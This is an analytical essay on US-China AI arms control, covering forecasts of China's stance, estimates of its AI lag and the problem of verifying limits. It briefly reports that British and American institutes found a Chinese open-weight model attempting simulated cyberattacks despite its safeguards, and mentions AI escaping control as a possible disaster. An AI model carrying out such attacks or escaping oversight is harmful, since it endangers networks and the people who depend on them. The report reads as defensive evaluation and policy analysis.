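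Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg distrust Beijing still more, but they argue that it strongly favors arms control on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, gives two reasons. The first is that China trails in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. The second is that China intends to cheat. They argue that the law would compel American companies to obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet violations during the Cold War. They expect Beijing to campaign for global rules, to help design the institutions that write them, and to take part only where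 it sees a comparative advantage. They want Washington to refuse to negotiate and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise.

This prediction depends heavily on the claim about cheating. China's compliance record is mixed, since the country has undergone hundreds of chemical weapons inspections but also faces a disputed American accusation that it conducted a secret nuclear test. Still, Dodge and Hochberg's argument can be checked. A government that meant to cheat would favour broad promises and resist inspection, so a Chinese offer to accept intrusive checks on its data centres would be strong evidence against their argument.

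*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a historical case for caution. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving and began to build freely, after the other signatories had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The institute concludes from these cases that Washington should talk to China and set up crisis channels but sign nothing that binds its companies. The naval example also supports Kimmel, because the treaty allowed Japan only about three-fifths of the American or British battleship tonnage, and Japanese naval officers resented that ratio for years before their government left.

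A government can gain from negotiating without planning to cheat. Kimmel, summarising China hawks' case, notes that long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which suits Beijing in some fields. Either government might also want something to announce at a summit, or a reputation as a responsible power. And the two could agree on words they understand differently. When Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may have meant protection for users, or protection of China's technology from foreigners. Kimmel accepts these points but does not think they make cooperation on safety hopeless.

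### The same weakness, opposite conclusions

Kimmel, Dodge and Hochberg all think that China is behind, but Kimmel concludes that it will avoid limits, while Dodge and Hochberg conclude that it wants them. A remark by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that the United States could hold safety talks "because we are in the lead" (Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, 2026) could support either conclusion. A Chinese official who suspects a trap would take it as confirmation that the leading country wants to write the rules while it still can. Dodge and Hochberg could take it as a reason for Americans to stay away from talks, since the leading country has the most to lose from rules.

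They disagree partly because they have different agreements in mind. Kimmel is thinking of proposals such as Plan A, in which both countries would declare their compute and stop training while the United States might well still lead. That would be a freeze, which holds each side at its present level and so preserves the gap between them. Dodge and Hochberg assume an agreement that only Americans would obey. China could sensibly refuse a verified freeze and sign a loose agreement in the same year.

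The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 do not help to decide between them, because the Chinese diplomats there complained about chip controls, as we would expect under both accounts. A better test would be a draft agreement with real inspections. Kimmel would expect Beijing to object to the limit itself, Dodge and Hochberg would expect it to praise the limit but object to the inspectors, and McGuire would expect it to ask for chips.

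### Narrow agreements on shared dangers

Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argued just before the Beijing summit that the American and Chinese governments could now have a discussion that was out of reach in 2024. Singer co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He writes that China has begun to invest more in AI safety, including its own tests for extreme risks. A model that helps someone attack banks or make a weapon can do catastrophic harm anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. The two countries' interests coincide on these dangers, and it matters less which of them is ahead.

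Singer would begin with testing methods. Each side could explain how it organises its red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix faults before release. He thinks neither side should reveal how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. He rejects any trade of chips for safety commitments, and thinks a grand bargain to end AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He therefore predicts risk-reduction measures and does not claim that China would accept a capability limit.

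Some Chinese scholars want much the same thing. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, accepts much of the skeptics' account of China's views in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao 2026). She writes that people in China widely believe American talk of security hides an intention to contain their country. She adds that Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust over time, whereas China more often needs trust before it will cooperate at all. When distrust is deep, China therefore sees a formal agreement on sensitive technology as riskier than it is worth.

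Even so, Xiao has not given up on agreements. She argues that AI is unpredictable and spreads quickly, so a failure in one country can easily harm others, and the two governments can cooperate on this risk without trusting each other. They could exchange information about failures and accidents, discuss how people misuse models, and keep a channel open for crises. In May 2026 she added that one side might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

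According to the same newsletter, Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes building on the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He suggests that Britain, France and Russia could join the statement, and that the United States and China could work out the practical details. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants red lines that both governments can accept.

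Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sets the most specific terms, with three conditions for cooperation in *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai 2026). Cooperation must be reciprocal, so that neither country writes the standards while the other submits to inspection. It must have boundaries. The two governments can discuss cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and nuclear command, but should not use AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. And governance must be open to other countries, especially developing ones, through the United Nations and other bodies.

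Cai's first condition matters most for a capability limit. She accepts shared formats for evaluating models and exchanges on testing methods, but rules out "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". Such audits would expose sensitive information, the same concern that makes China reluctant to reveal its warhead numbers. This condition would exclude many ways of checking what a company has trained. Her list does not mention chips, though, and inspectors could count chips in a data centre without seeing any weights. The article leaves open whether Beijing would accept such inspections.

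American advocates of narrow talks also want boundaries, but for a different purpose. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks, so that those disputes don't stop a modest exchange of technical practices. Cai wants Washington to stop using security as a reason for such restrictions. Both could agree to the same agenda, but the agreement would come under strain the next time the United States tightened its chip controls on security grounds.

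AI Safety in China points out that the Chinese scholars do not speak for their government, although they help shape the debate there. Xiao and Cai also wrote these articles in English for foreign readers, so the articles are better evidence of the terms Beijing is content for outsiders to hear than of the terms it would sign. The September agreement resembles what the scholars asked for, but it required little of China, and Kimmel, who expects no treaty, had also called for talks.

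Narrow agreements can also fail after they are signed. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not answer. Kimmel fears that an AI channel could go unused in the same way. Sharing safety methods is also difficult. A study by Ding, which Hatz reviews, found that when the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Singer tries to reduce that risk by limiting what the two sides would discuss, but the more he leaves out, the less they would learn from each other.

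### A different technology

The first three predictions assume that nuclear arms control and AI limits are similar enough for one to be evidence about the other. Many critics doubt this. Hatz collects their reasons, several of which affect what a country would give up by accepting a limit or how a government could enforce it.

Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout an economy. A cap on warheads doesn't affect hospitals or software companies, but a cap on training compute would limit what every user of the resulting models could do and lower companies' revenue. Cai observes that AI, once widely deployed, will be part of products, factories and infrastructure, so distrust over it could spread to ordinary trade. AI's military and civilian uses are also hard to separate. Dodge and Hochberg write that one model can draft a legal brief, a fraudulent email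 and a protein design on the same day without any change that an inspector could see. They conclude that treating AI as a weapon to count and cap is a category error. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, working from a conversation with one of them.

Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead the development of AI. When Washington signed New START, it limited its own forces, whereas a limit on frontier models would have to bind companies that compete with each other and with foreign rivals. It is unclear which government would find this easier. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, notes that China already requires models to be registered and tested. Federal review in the United States is formally voluntary. Beijing may therefore be better equipped to enforce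 a limit at home. Dodge and Hochberg do not dispute that Beijing has this power, but they think it would choose not to use it.

AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons. Armies can keep a warhead design for decades, but AI developers find ways to get more out of the same chips every few months, so a compute limit that looked strict when diplomats agreed on it could be loose by the time it took effect.

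Inspectors would also have less to find. Advanced chips are the nearest thing in AI to enriched uranium, because a few firms control their supply. But Hatz, citing Sastry and colleagues, notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities in a way that has no direct nuclear equivalent. R Street Institute objects that AI has no measure like naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, argues more optimistically that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

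Finally, specialists still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes from AI are, whereas the bombings of August 1945 showed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. A government that thinks the worst AI outcomes are remote will not give up much to prevent them.

These differences would hinder Washington as much as Beijing, so they do not yield a forecast for China in particular. A Chinese refusal to accept an AI cap might have nothing to do with its nuclear habits. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" comes closest to a prediction along these lines, although his main reason is the rivalry between the two countries. He thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, and that each government will reduce risks at home for its own security, whatever the other does. Talks could still help both do this better. He suggests that if a technique made a model 25 per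 cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even an adversary to have it. He would walk away from talks if Chinese officials came only to trade safety measures for chips.

Hatz defends the comparison against its critics. She finds that researchers use nuclear history for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike, such as borrowing concepts from deterrence theory or learning which approaches fail. The analogy is imperfect but has "partial utility", according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. China's nuclear record may therefore be a poor guide to the terms of an AI agreement, because nobody can count models as they count missiles. It may still be a good guide to how officials in Beijing will receive an American proposal, because many of the same suspicions apply.

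### Where the predictions part

The disagreements come down to several points of fact:

- How far behind China is, and whether it is gaining. If Kimmel is right about China's reasons for waiting, a closing gap should bring it nearer to negotiating. McGuire thinks that the hope of catching up is what stops it from negotiating seriously.
- Whether a trailing country gains from a limit. Dodge and Hochberg say that it does, while Boudreaux and colleagues' reading of the Baruch Plan suggests that it loses. The answer may differ between a freeze and a common ceiling, a limit set at the same level for both sides, which would bind the leader first.
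- What chip export controls do to Beijing's willingness. McGuire expects tighter controls to increase it eventually. Xiao's description of Chinese fears of containment suggests that they would reduce it. Experts split along similar lines in May, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.
- Whether China's leaders think that AI itself endangers China. Singer's prediction needs this to be true, at least for the most extreme risks. McGuire's needs them to fear the American lead more.
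- What China's own proposals would oblige it to do. Dodge and Hochberg would expect to find nothing that slows a Chinese company. If Cai's principle of reciprocity describes official policy, the proposals should contain duties for China too.
- How China behaves in talks, including whether it sends technical experts, what it asks for in return, and whether anyone answers when the other side uses the AI incident channel.
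- Whether Washington refuses the same things, such as foreign inspectors in data centres, which would suggest that the technology is a bigger obstacle than China's rank.

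## How close China is to the United States in AI

In 2026, estimates of how far China's best AI models trailed the best American ones ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months or more. The estimates differ partly because each new release changes the gap, but more because analysts measure it in different ways. They can compare two models' scores, the time one took to match the other, the computing power behind them or the number of people who use them, and China's position looks different on each measure.

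### How analysts compute a lag in months

A lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each open-weight model's lag on the day its weights were published. He counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index.

The best open-weight model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached Kimi's score around 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because a lag computed this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. The estimate also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October,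 and counting from then would bring the lag at release under two months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) still used the seven-month figure, which mostly reflects models from before 2026. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This only approximates the gap between the two countries, because although most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, the true lag would be shorter if a Chinese company had a better closed model.

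Two government institutes that tested the same model disagreed about how far behind it was. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared cyberattack skills and put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind American models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The institutes used different tests, so both estimates could be right.

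### Scores on the same tests

The case for parity was strongest in July, when Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

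Other tests were less flattering. Kimi K3 solved about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, where some American models came close to 90 per cent, according to The Decoder. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Given 41 known flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, it never produced an attack that took full control of the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. The institutes called these results preliminary, because they could run only some of their tests on Kimi. But Moonshot's own figures were also mixed. Of the 35 benchmarks that it published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on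 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, combines several such tests into one index. In October it replaced much of the index, and the gap between the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and the best open-weight model, by then Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 3 points to 12, with Claude scoring 58 and Kimi 46. About 60 per cent of the new index uses private questions or withheld answers. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so one explanation is that public tests had overstated Kimi's ability. The new index also includes scientific research tasks, on which Kimi scored 34 per cent and the leader 63. But Kimi beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according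 to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, widening the gap to 19 points.

Some widely quoted figures are much smaller. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7 per cent as of March, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Stanford's comparison refers to a leaderboard. The best-known leaderboards rate models by how often people prefer one model's answer to another's, and percentage gaps between these ratings are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero.

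Kimi K3 scored 1,679 points in front-end coding and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, a difference of 48 points or about 3 per cent. In the standard formula for such ratings, a model that is *d* points ahead wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is about 57 per cent for a 48-point lead. Voters would therefore prefer Kimi K3 somewhat more often than not, but that preference cannot be converted into a lead in months.

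### Why a short lag can hide a wide gap

Estimates of the lag compare models that the public can use. Leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the error in the estimate depends on which side holds them back for longer. If an American company kept a model in internal testing for four months and a Chinese company released an equal one after a month, the public lag would understate the real one by three months. Outsiders can't correct for this, because companies seldom disclose when they finished training a model.

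Chinese developers may also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder found some support for this in the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3. That evidence is indirect, since limited computing power or different priorities could also explain the weakness. Kratsios also speaks for a government that is competing with China. The newsletter Interconnects credited Kimi K3 to Moonshot's good work on data, algorithms and architecture, done with far fewer resources than its American rivals have.

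If distillation did help much, part of the lag is the time it takes to learn from a model after it goes on sale. A company that relied on this method could stay close to the leader but would struggle to overtake it, and would lose its source if the leader stopped selling access.

The capability gap also depends on the pace of progress, since it is roughly the lag multiplied by the rate at which the leader improves. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than it did over the two years before. At the new pace, a lag of four months represents as much capability as a lag of about 7.6 months did at the old one, assuming that a point on the index means the same thing throughout. If it does, much of the apparent narrowing from seven months to four reflects faster progress per month, not a smaller gap in capability.

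### Compute and money

The gap in training compute is much wider than the gap in model performance. Epoch estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 3.5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, and that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. Moonshot used roughly one-eightieth as much compute, yet its model scored 145 on Epoch's index and Grok 3 scored 139. In those nine months, developers had learned a great deal about getting more out of each operation. Epoch's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is higher than for Kimi K2 Thinking, at 1.5 × 10^25, but Epoch labels it speculative.

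Chinese models have grown since then. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and a larger model usually takes more compute to train. But the United States still has far more money for buying chips. According to The Next Web, Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures leave out Chinese government spending, so the real ratio is probably lower.

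China's own chip industry can't yet make up the difference. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them without ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which the Netherlands has not let ASML sell to China. Without those machines, advanced chips are harder and more expensive to produce. In *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, a commentator wrote that export controls had pushed Chinese developers to concentrate on efficiency and on running their models on domestic hardware. Efficiency helps explain why China is much closer to the United States in models than in compute.

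### Strengths that a lag leaves out

China's position can also be better than the lag suggests, because many users don't need the best model and Chinese models are often cheap. Moonshot's price is a quarter of Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5.2, for both input and output text, based on figures in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also described Chinese open models as drastically cheaper. But this price advantage is less secure than it was. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the October index, nine points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about an eighth of the cost per task of Claude Opus 5.5.

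China has a clearer lead in open-weight models. By Raschka's method, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. According to Huxiu's commentator, Chinese models made up about 41 per cent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Judging mainly by adoption, he found that the gap varied by task. Chinese models had nearly caught up in everyday conversation in Chinese and in reading documents, but he thought they needed another one to two years on long, complicated programming jobs. Among ordinary consumers worldwide, ChatGPT was still far ahead.

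China also has more companies near the front. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. In September, *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as closing the American lead. The failure of one Chinese company would therefore set China back less than the failure of Anthropic or OpenAI would set back the United States, but an agreement would also have to bind more companies.

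Talent and energy matter more to the future gap than to the present one. The Next Web, citing the Stanford index, reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017 and that China leads in energy infrastructure. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, so a country with plenty of power can expand quickly once it has enough chips. China does not have enough, and its energy advantage will matter less until it does.

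### A stock of warheads and a moving frontier

China's gap with the United States in warheads is far wider than any gap in AI models, but it may matter less to China's security. Warheads last for decades, and a government that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack can decide that it has enough.

AI has no agreed level of capability that counts as enough. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that set off a fall in American technology stocks in January 2025, scored 139 on Epoch's index. By December 2025 the best American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154. If China had decided in January that R1 was good enough, it would have been 15 points behind by the end of the year, almost twice the average gap of 8 points that Epoch found between open and closed models in 2026. China has to improve as fast as the United States to keep the gap from growing.

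China has been a near-peer in AI models for some time, but according to Epoch, every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. China could remain a near-peer for years, a few months behind, without ever catching up. In nuclear weapons, by contrast, it could stay far short of parity and still have all the weapons it needs.

The contrast is weaker for some tasks. Last year's model may be good enough for a hospital that wants to summarise patient records, and a state that wants to break into small, badly defended networks may already have what it needs. Kimi K3 completed the full 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. But being a few months behind could be serious where two powers use AI against each other, for instance to find and repair software flaws before the other side exploits them.

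### How China describes its own position

Chinese public descriptions of the country's position in AI vary with the audience. China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, stresses how small the gap with the United States is and how many Chinese developers now match DeepSeek. Huxiu's commentator, writing for Chinese readers, rejected both the claim that China was a full generation behind and the claim that it had caught up. In diplomacy, Chinese officials call China the world's largest developing country and present its AI policy as support for other developing countries.

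A newspaper report of a 3 per cent gap is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe, since state media have reason to celebrate national success. Developing-country status also helps China by supporting its requests for access to technology and for lighter obligations. China can hold these positions together fairly easily, because it may well be nearly level with the United States in chatbots, behind in scientific work and far behind in chips. The Foreign Ministry's standard line on nuclear talks is that China's forces are on a different scale, but China's AI diplomacy has no equivalent. Officials who accept the small estimates of the gap could not easily make that argument about models, though they could still make it about compute.

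Beijing's private estimate of its gap with the United States matters most because, as Finke suggests, the incentives of countries entering an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next. An official who thinks China is six weeks behind would weigh the same proposal differently from one who thinks it is a year behind.

### Which scale a limit would use

Model scores are the wrong measure for judging how a limit on compute would affect each country. A ceiling of 10^26 operations on any single training run would have ruled out Grok 3 in 2025, but Epoch estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Max used far less compute. If a limit restricted the total number of chips in each country, the relevant measure would be national stocks of advanced chips, where China is furthest behind. AI could still progress under either kind of limit. Finke points out that a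 cap on training compute would not halt AI development, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. Chinese companies have had to be good at making such improvements.

The lag and the common indexes would matter for a limit on models themselves, such as a ban on training any system above a certain level of ability. The two governments would have to agree on a test. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, the gap between the leader and Kimi K3.1 Pro quadrupled, so the choice of test could decide which country's models came under the ban first. The agreement would also have to cover models that companies keep to themselves, because the strongest ones are among them.

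China's rank in AI matters least for limits on how AI is used. A rule against AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power grids becomes relevant once a model can do such harm, and the joint British and American test suggests that Chinese open-weight models are beginning to reach that point. In that test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. AISI warned that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That risk would remain even if China fell further behind, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it.

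## When a trailing power gains from a limit

A country that trails its rival can gain or lose from a limit, depending on how the limit changes the gap and how much danger it removes. Forecasters who all think China trails in AI often have different agreements in mind, and a simple inequality helps distinguish those agreements.

### Weighing a limit

Suppose that a government accepts a limit when

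Δp × D > G + E + C

- Δp is the fall in the chance of a disaster, such as a nuclear war or an AI system that escapes control.
- D is the damage that the disaster would do.
- G is the relative gain that the country forgoes, meaning the ground it would otherwise have made up on its rival. G is negative if the limit improves the country's position.
- E is the exposure cost of verification.
- C is the loss that the country expects if its rival cheats.

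The inequality is an original illustration, not a model from the scholarly literature, and all the numbers are invented. D is 200 throughout.

| Proposal to China | Δp | Δp × D | G | E | C | G + E + C | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cap | 1% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Refuses |
| Common ceiling on AI | 4% | 8 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Accepts |
| Freeze on AI | 4% | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | Refuses |
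| Common ceiling on AI, with less danger removed | 2% | 4 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Refuses |

In the nuclear case, if Beijing believes that its ability to retaliate already makes war unlikely, a cap would remove little danger. Beijing would also have to stay far behind in warheads and let inspectors see its small arsenal.

Suppose Beijing thinks a limit on AI would remove four times as much danger as a nuclear limit. Inspection would also expose more, because data centres hold commercial as well as military secrets, and cheating would be a greater risk, because a hidden training run is harder to spot than a missile silo. Under these assumptions, China would accept a common ceiling on training compute, because the ceiling would bind American companies first and let China gain a little ground. It would refuse a freeze, which would remove the same danger but keep China behind.

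China is equally far behind in all three AI cases, but its decision differs. It accepts the common ceiling only if it expects the danger to fall by more than 2.5 percentage points, and the freeze only if it expects a fall of more than 5 points. The form of a limit and the danger a government perceives can therefore matter more than how close it is to its rival.

The size of the gap still matters because it affects G, which depends on where a government expects to be without the limit. Suppose that China is four months behind and that each month is worth one unit. If Beijing expects the gap to stay at four months, G is zero, and it accepts the freeze because the benefit of 8 exceeds its other losses of 6. If it expects to draw level, G is 4, as in the table. If it expects to overtake the United States and lead by four months, G is 8, and its total loss of 14 far exceeds the benefit. A power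 that expects to overtake loses most from a freeze, and it also has less reason to like a common ceiling, since it expects to reach the ceiling first.

McGuire's case for widening the American lead relies on the same effect in reverse. If Beijing expected to fall from four months behind to eight, it would readily accept a freeze, which would save it 4 units. The nuclear record suggests that the effect is weaker in practice than the arithmetic implies.

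An agreement also has to suit Washington. Suppose that the United States loses whatever ground China gains, and that both governments put the same values on everything else. Under the common ceiling, Washington's losses are then 1 from ground given up and 3 each from inspection and cheating. The total of 7 is less than the benefit of 8, so both sign. If both thought the limit would remove only three points of danger, the benefit would be 6, equal to the losses from inspection and cheating, and no limit could leave both better off. Negotiators can shift relative gains between the sides by changing a ceiling's level, but they cannot remove the burden of checking compliance that way.

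More inspection lowers C by making cheating less likely to succeed, but it raises E by revealing more to the rival.

### What inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, despite the expense of building them, because inspections can reveal information that a rival could use against the inspected state. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a government could calm that fear by letting inspectors in.

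In one model of arms control, a state may build new weapons while a rival monitors it. The faster the state could arm in secret, and the more its new weapons would change the balance of power, the better the rival's chance of catching it must be for a deal to hold. But inspectors also learn where a base is weak and what else a factory makes. If they learn too much, the rival does better by attacking or building up than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to the rival without leaving the inspected state too vulnerable.

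Suppose a deal needs a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation. If the rival's satellites and spies already give it a 70 per cent chance, the two states can agree without inspections. If they give it only 40 per cent, inspectors must make up the difference, and the deal fails if they also learn enough about the inspected state to make attacking it worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

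The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because conscription and civilian aircraft factories allowed both to expand quickly. Inspectors could have checked those limits, but Britain feared that inspections would expose what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

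Careful design can reduce how much a country must reveal to inspectors, as it did in the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The negotiators settled on continuous monitoring of one production site in each country. At the Soviet plant, a sensor at the gate could tell a banned missile from a similar permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design.

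Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk of inspection. Coe and Vaynman report in their online appendix that the Politburo concluded its generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and disorder. A government's estimate of this risk can fall when its leaders stop trusting the officials who assess it.

Outsiders can easily misread a country's resistance to inspections, as they did with Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. A full check would have taken them into Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors to data centres would likewise be weak evidence for Dodge and Hochberg's claim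 that Beijing means to cheat.

Demands for inspection can be misleading too. Wu recounts in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* how Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, added on-site inspections to two proposals for strategic arms talks so that Moscow would reject them. Moscow rejected both, and the two sides settled on the plan Kissinger preferred.

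Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the problem largely from what officials said and wrote, and officials can use secrecy as an excuse, as the Soviet generals did. The evidence is still broad, because it comes from three very different settings whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

### Technologies with civilian uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how a technology's civilian uses affect the same problem. They rated 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons, on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would see.

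Long-range missiles became easy to tell apart from civilian technology and have few uses, and the superpowers limited them. Military and civilian nuclear material are harder to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear sites are separate from the rest of a country's military and economy, so most states have been willing to let inspectors in.

Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination, low distinguishability and high integration, a "dead zone". They place cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology in this zone, and find almost no agreements limiting any technology there. The main exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for checking compliance.

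American and Soviet negotiators ran into this problem when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and Washington refused but struggled to show how anyone could verify that the shuttle was harmless. Talks failed in 1979, 1982 and 1989. The two governments did sign treaties on long-range missiles in 1979 and intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

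Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and controls on military AI to face insurmountable obstacles. They accept that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up, and that parity may be essential. But they expect parity to help much more with missiles than with technologies in the dead zone. If they are right, China could catch up in AI and still have no agreement that either government was willing to verify.

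Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the opposite conclusion about the most extreme case, a state project to build superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that such a project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the economy, so states could verify an agreement not to pursue it. Their argument fits a secret government programme better than today's industry, in which companies train frontier models and sell access to them. If superintelligence is developed through commercial models, inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous training runs from those for ordinary products, which is the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

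A technology can also move into or out of the dead zone. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so American analysts had trouble telling them apart. By 1971 the missiles sat in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger, and analysts could easily tell which was which. This change removed one obstacle to a treaty, though neither government had made it to help arms control.

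### Data centres and models

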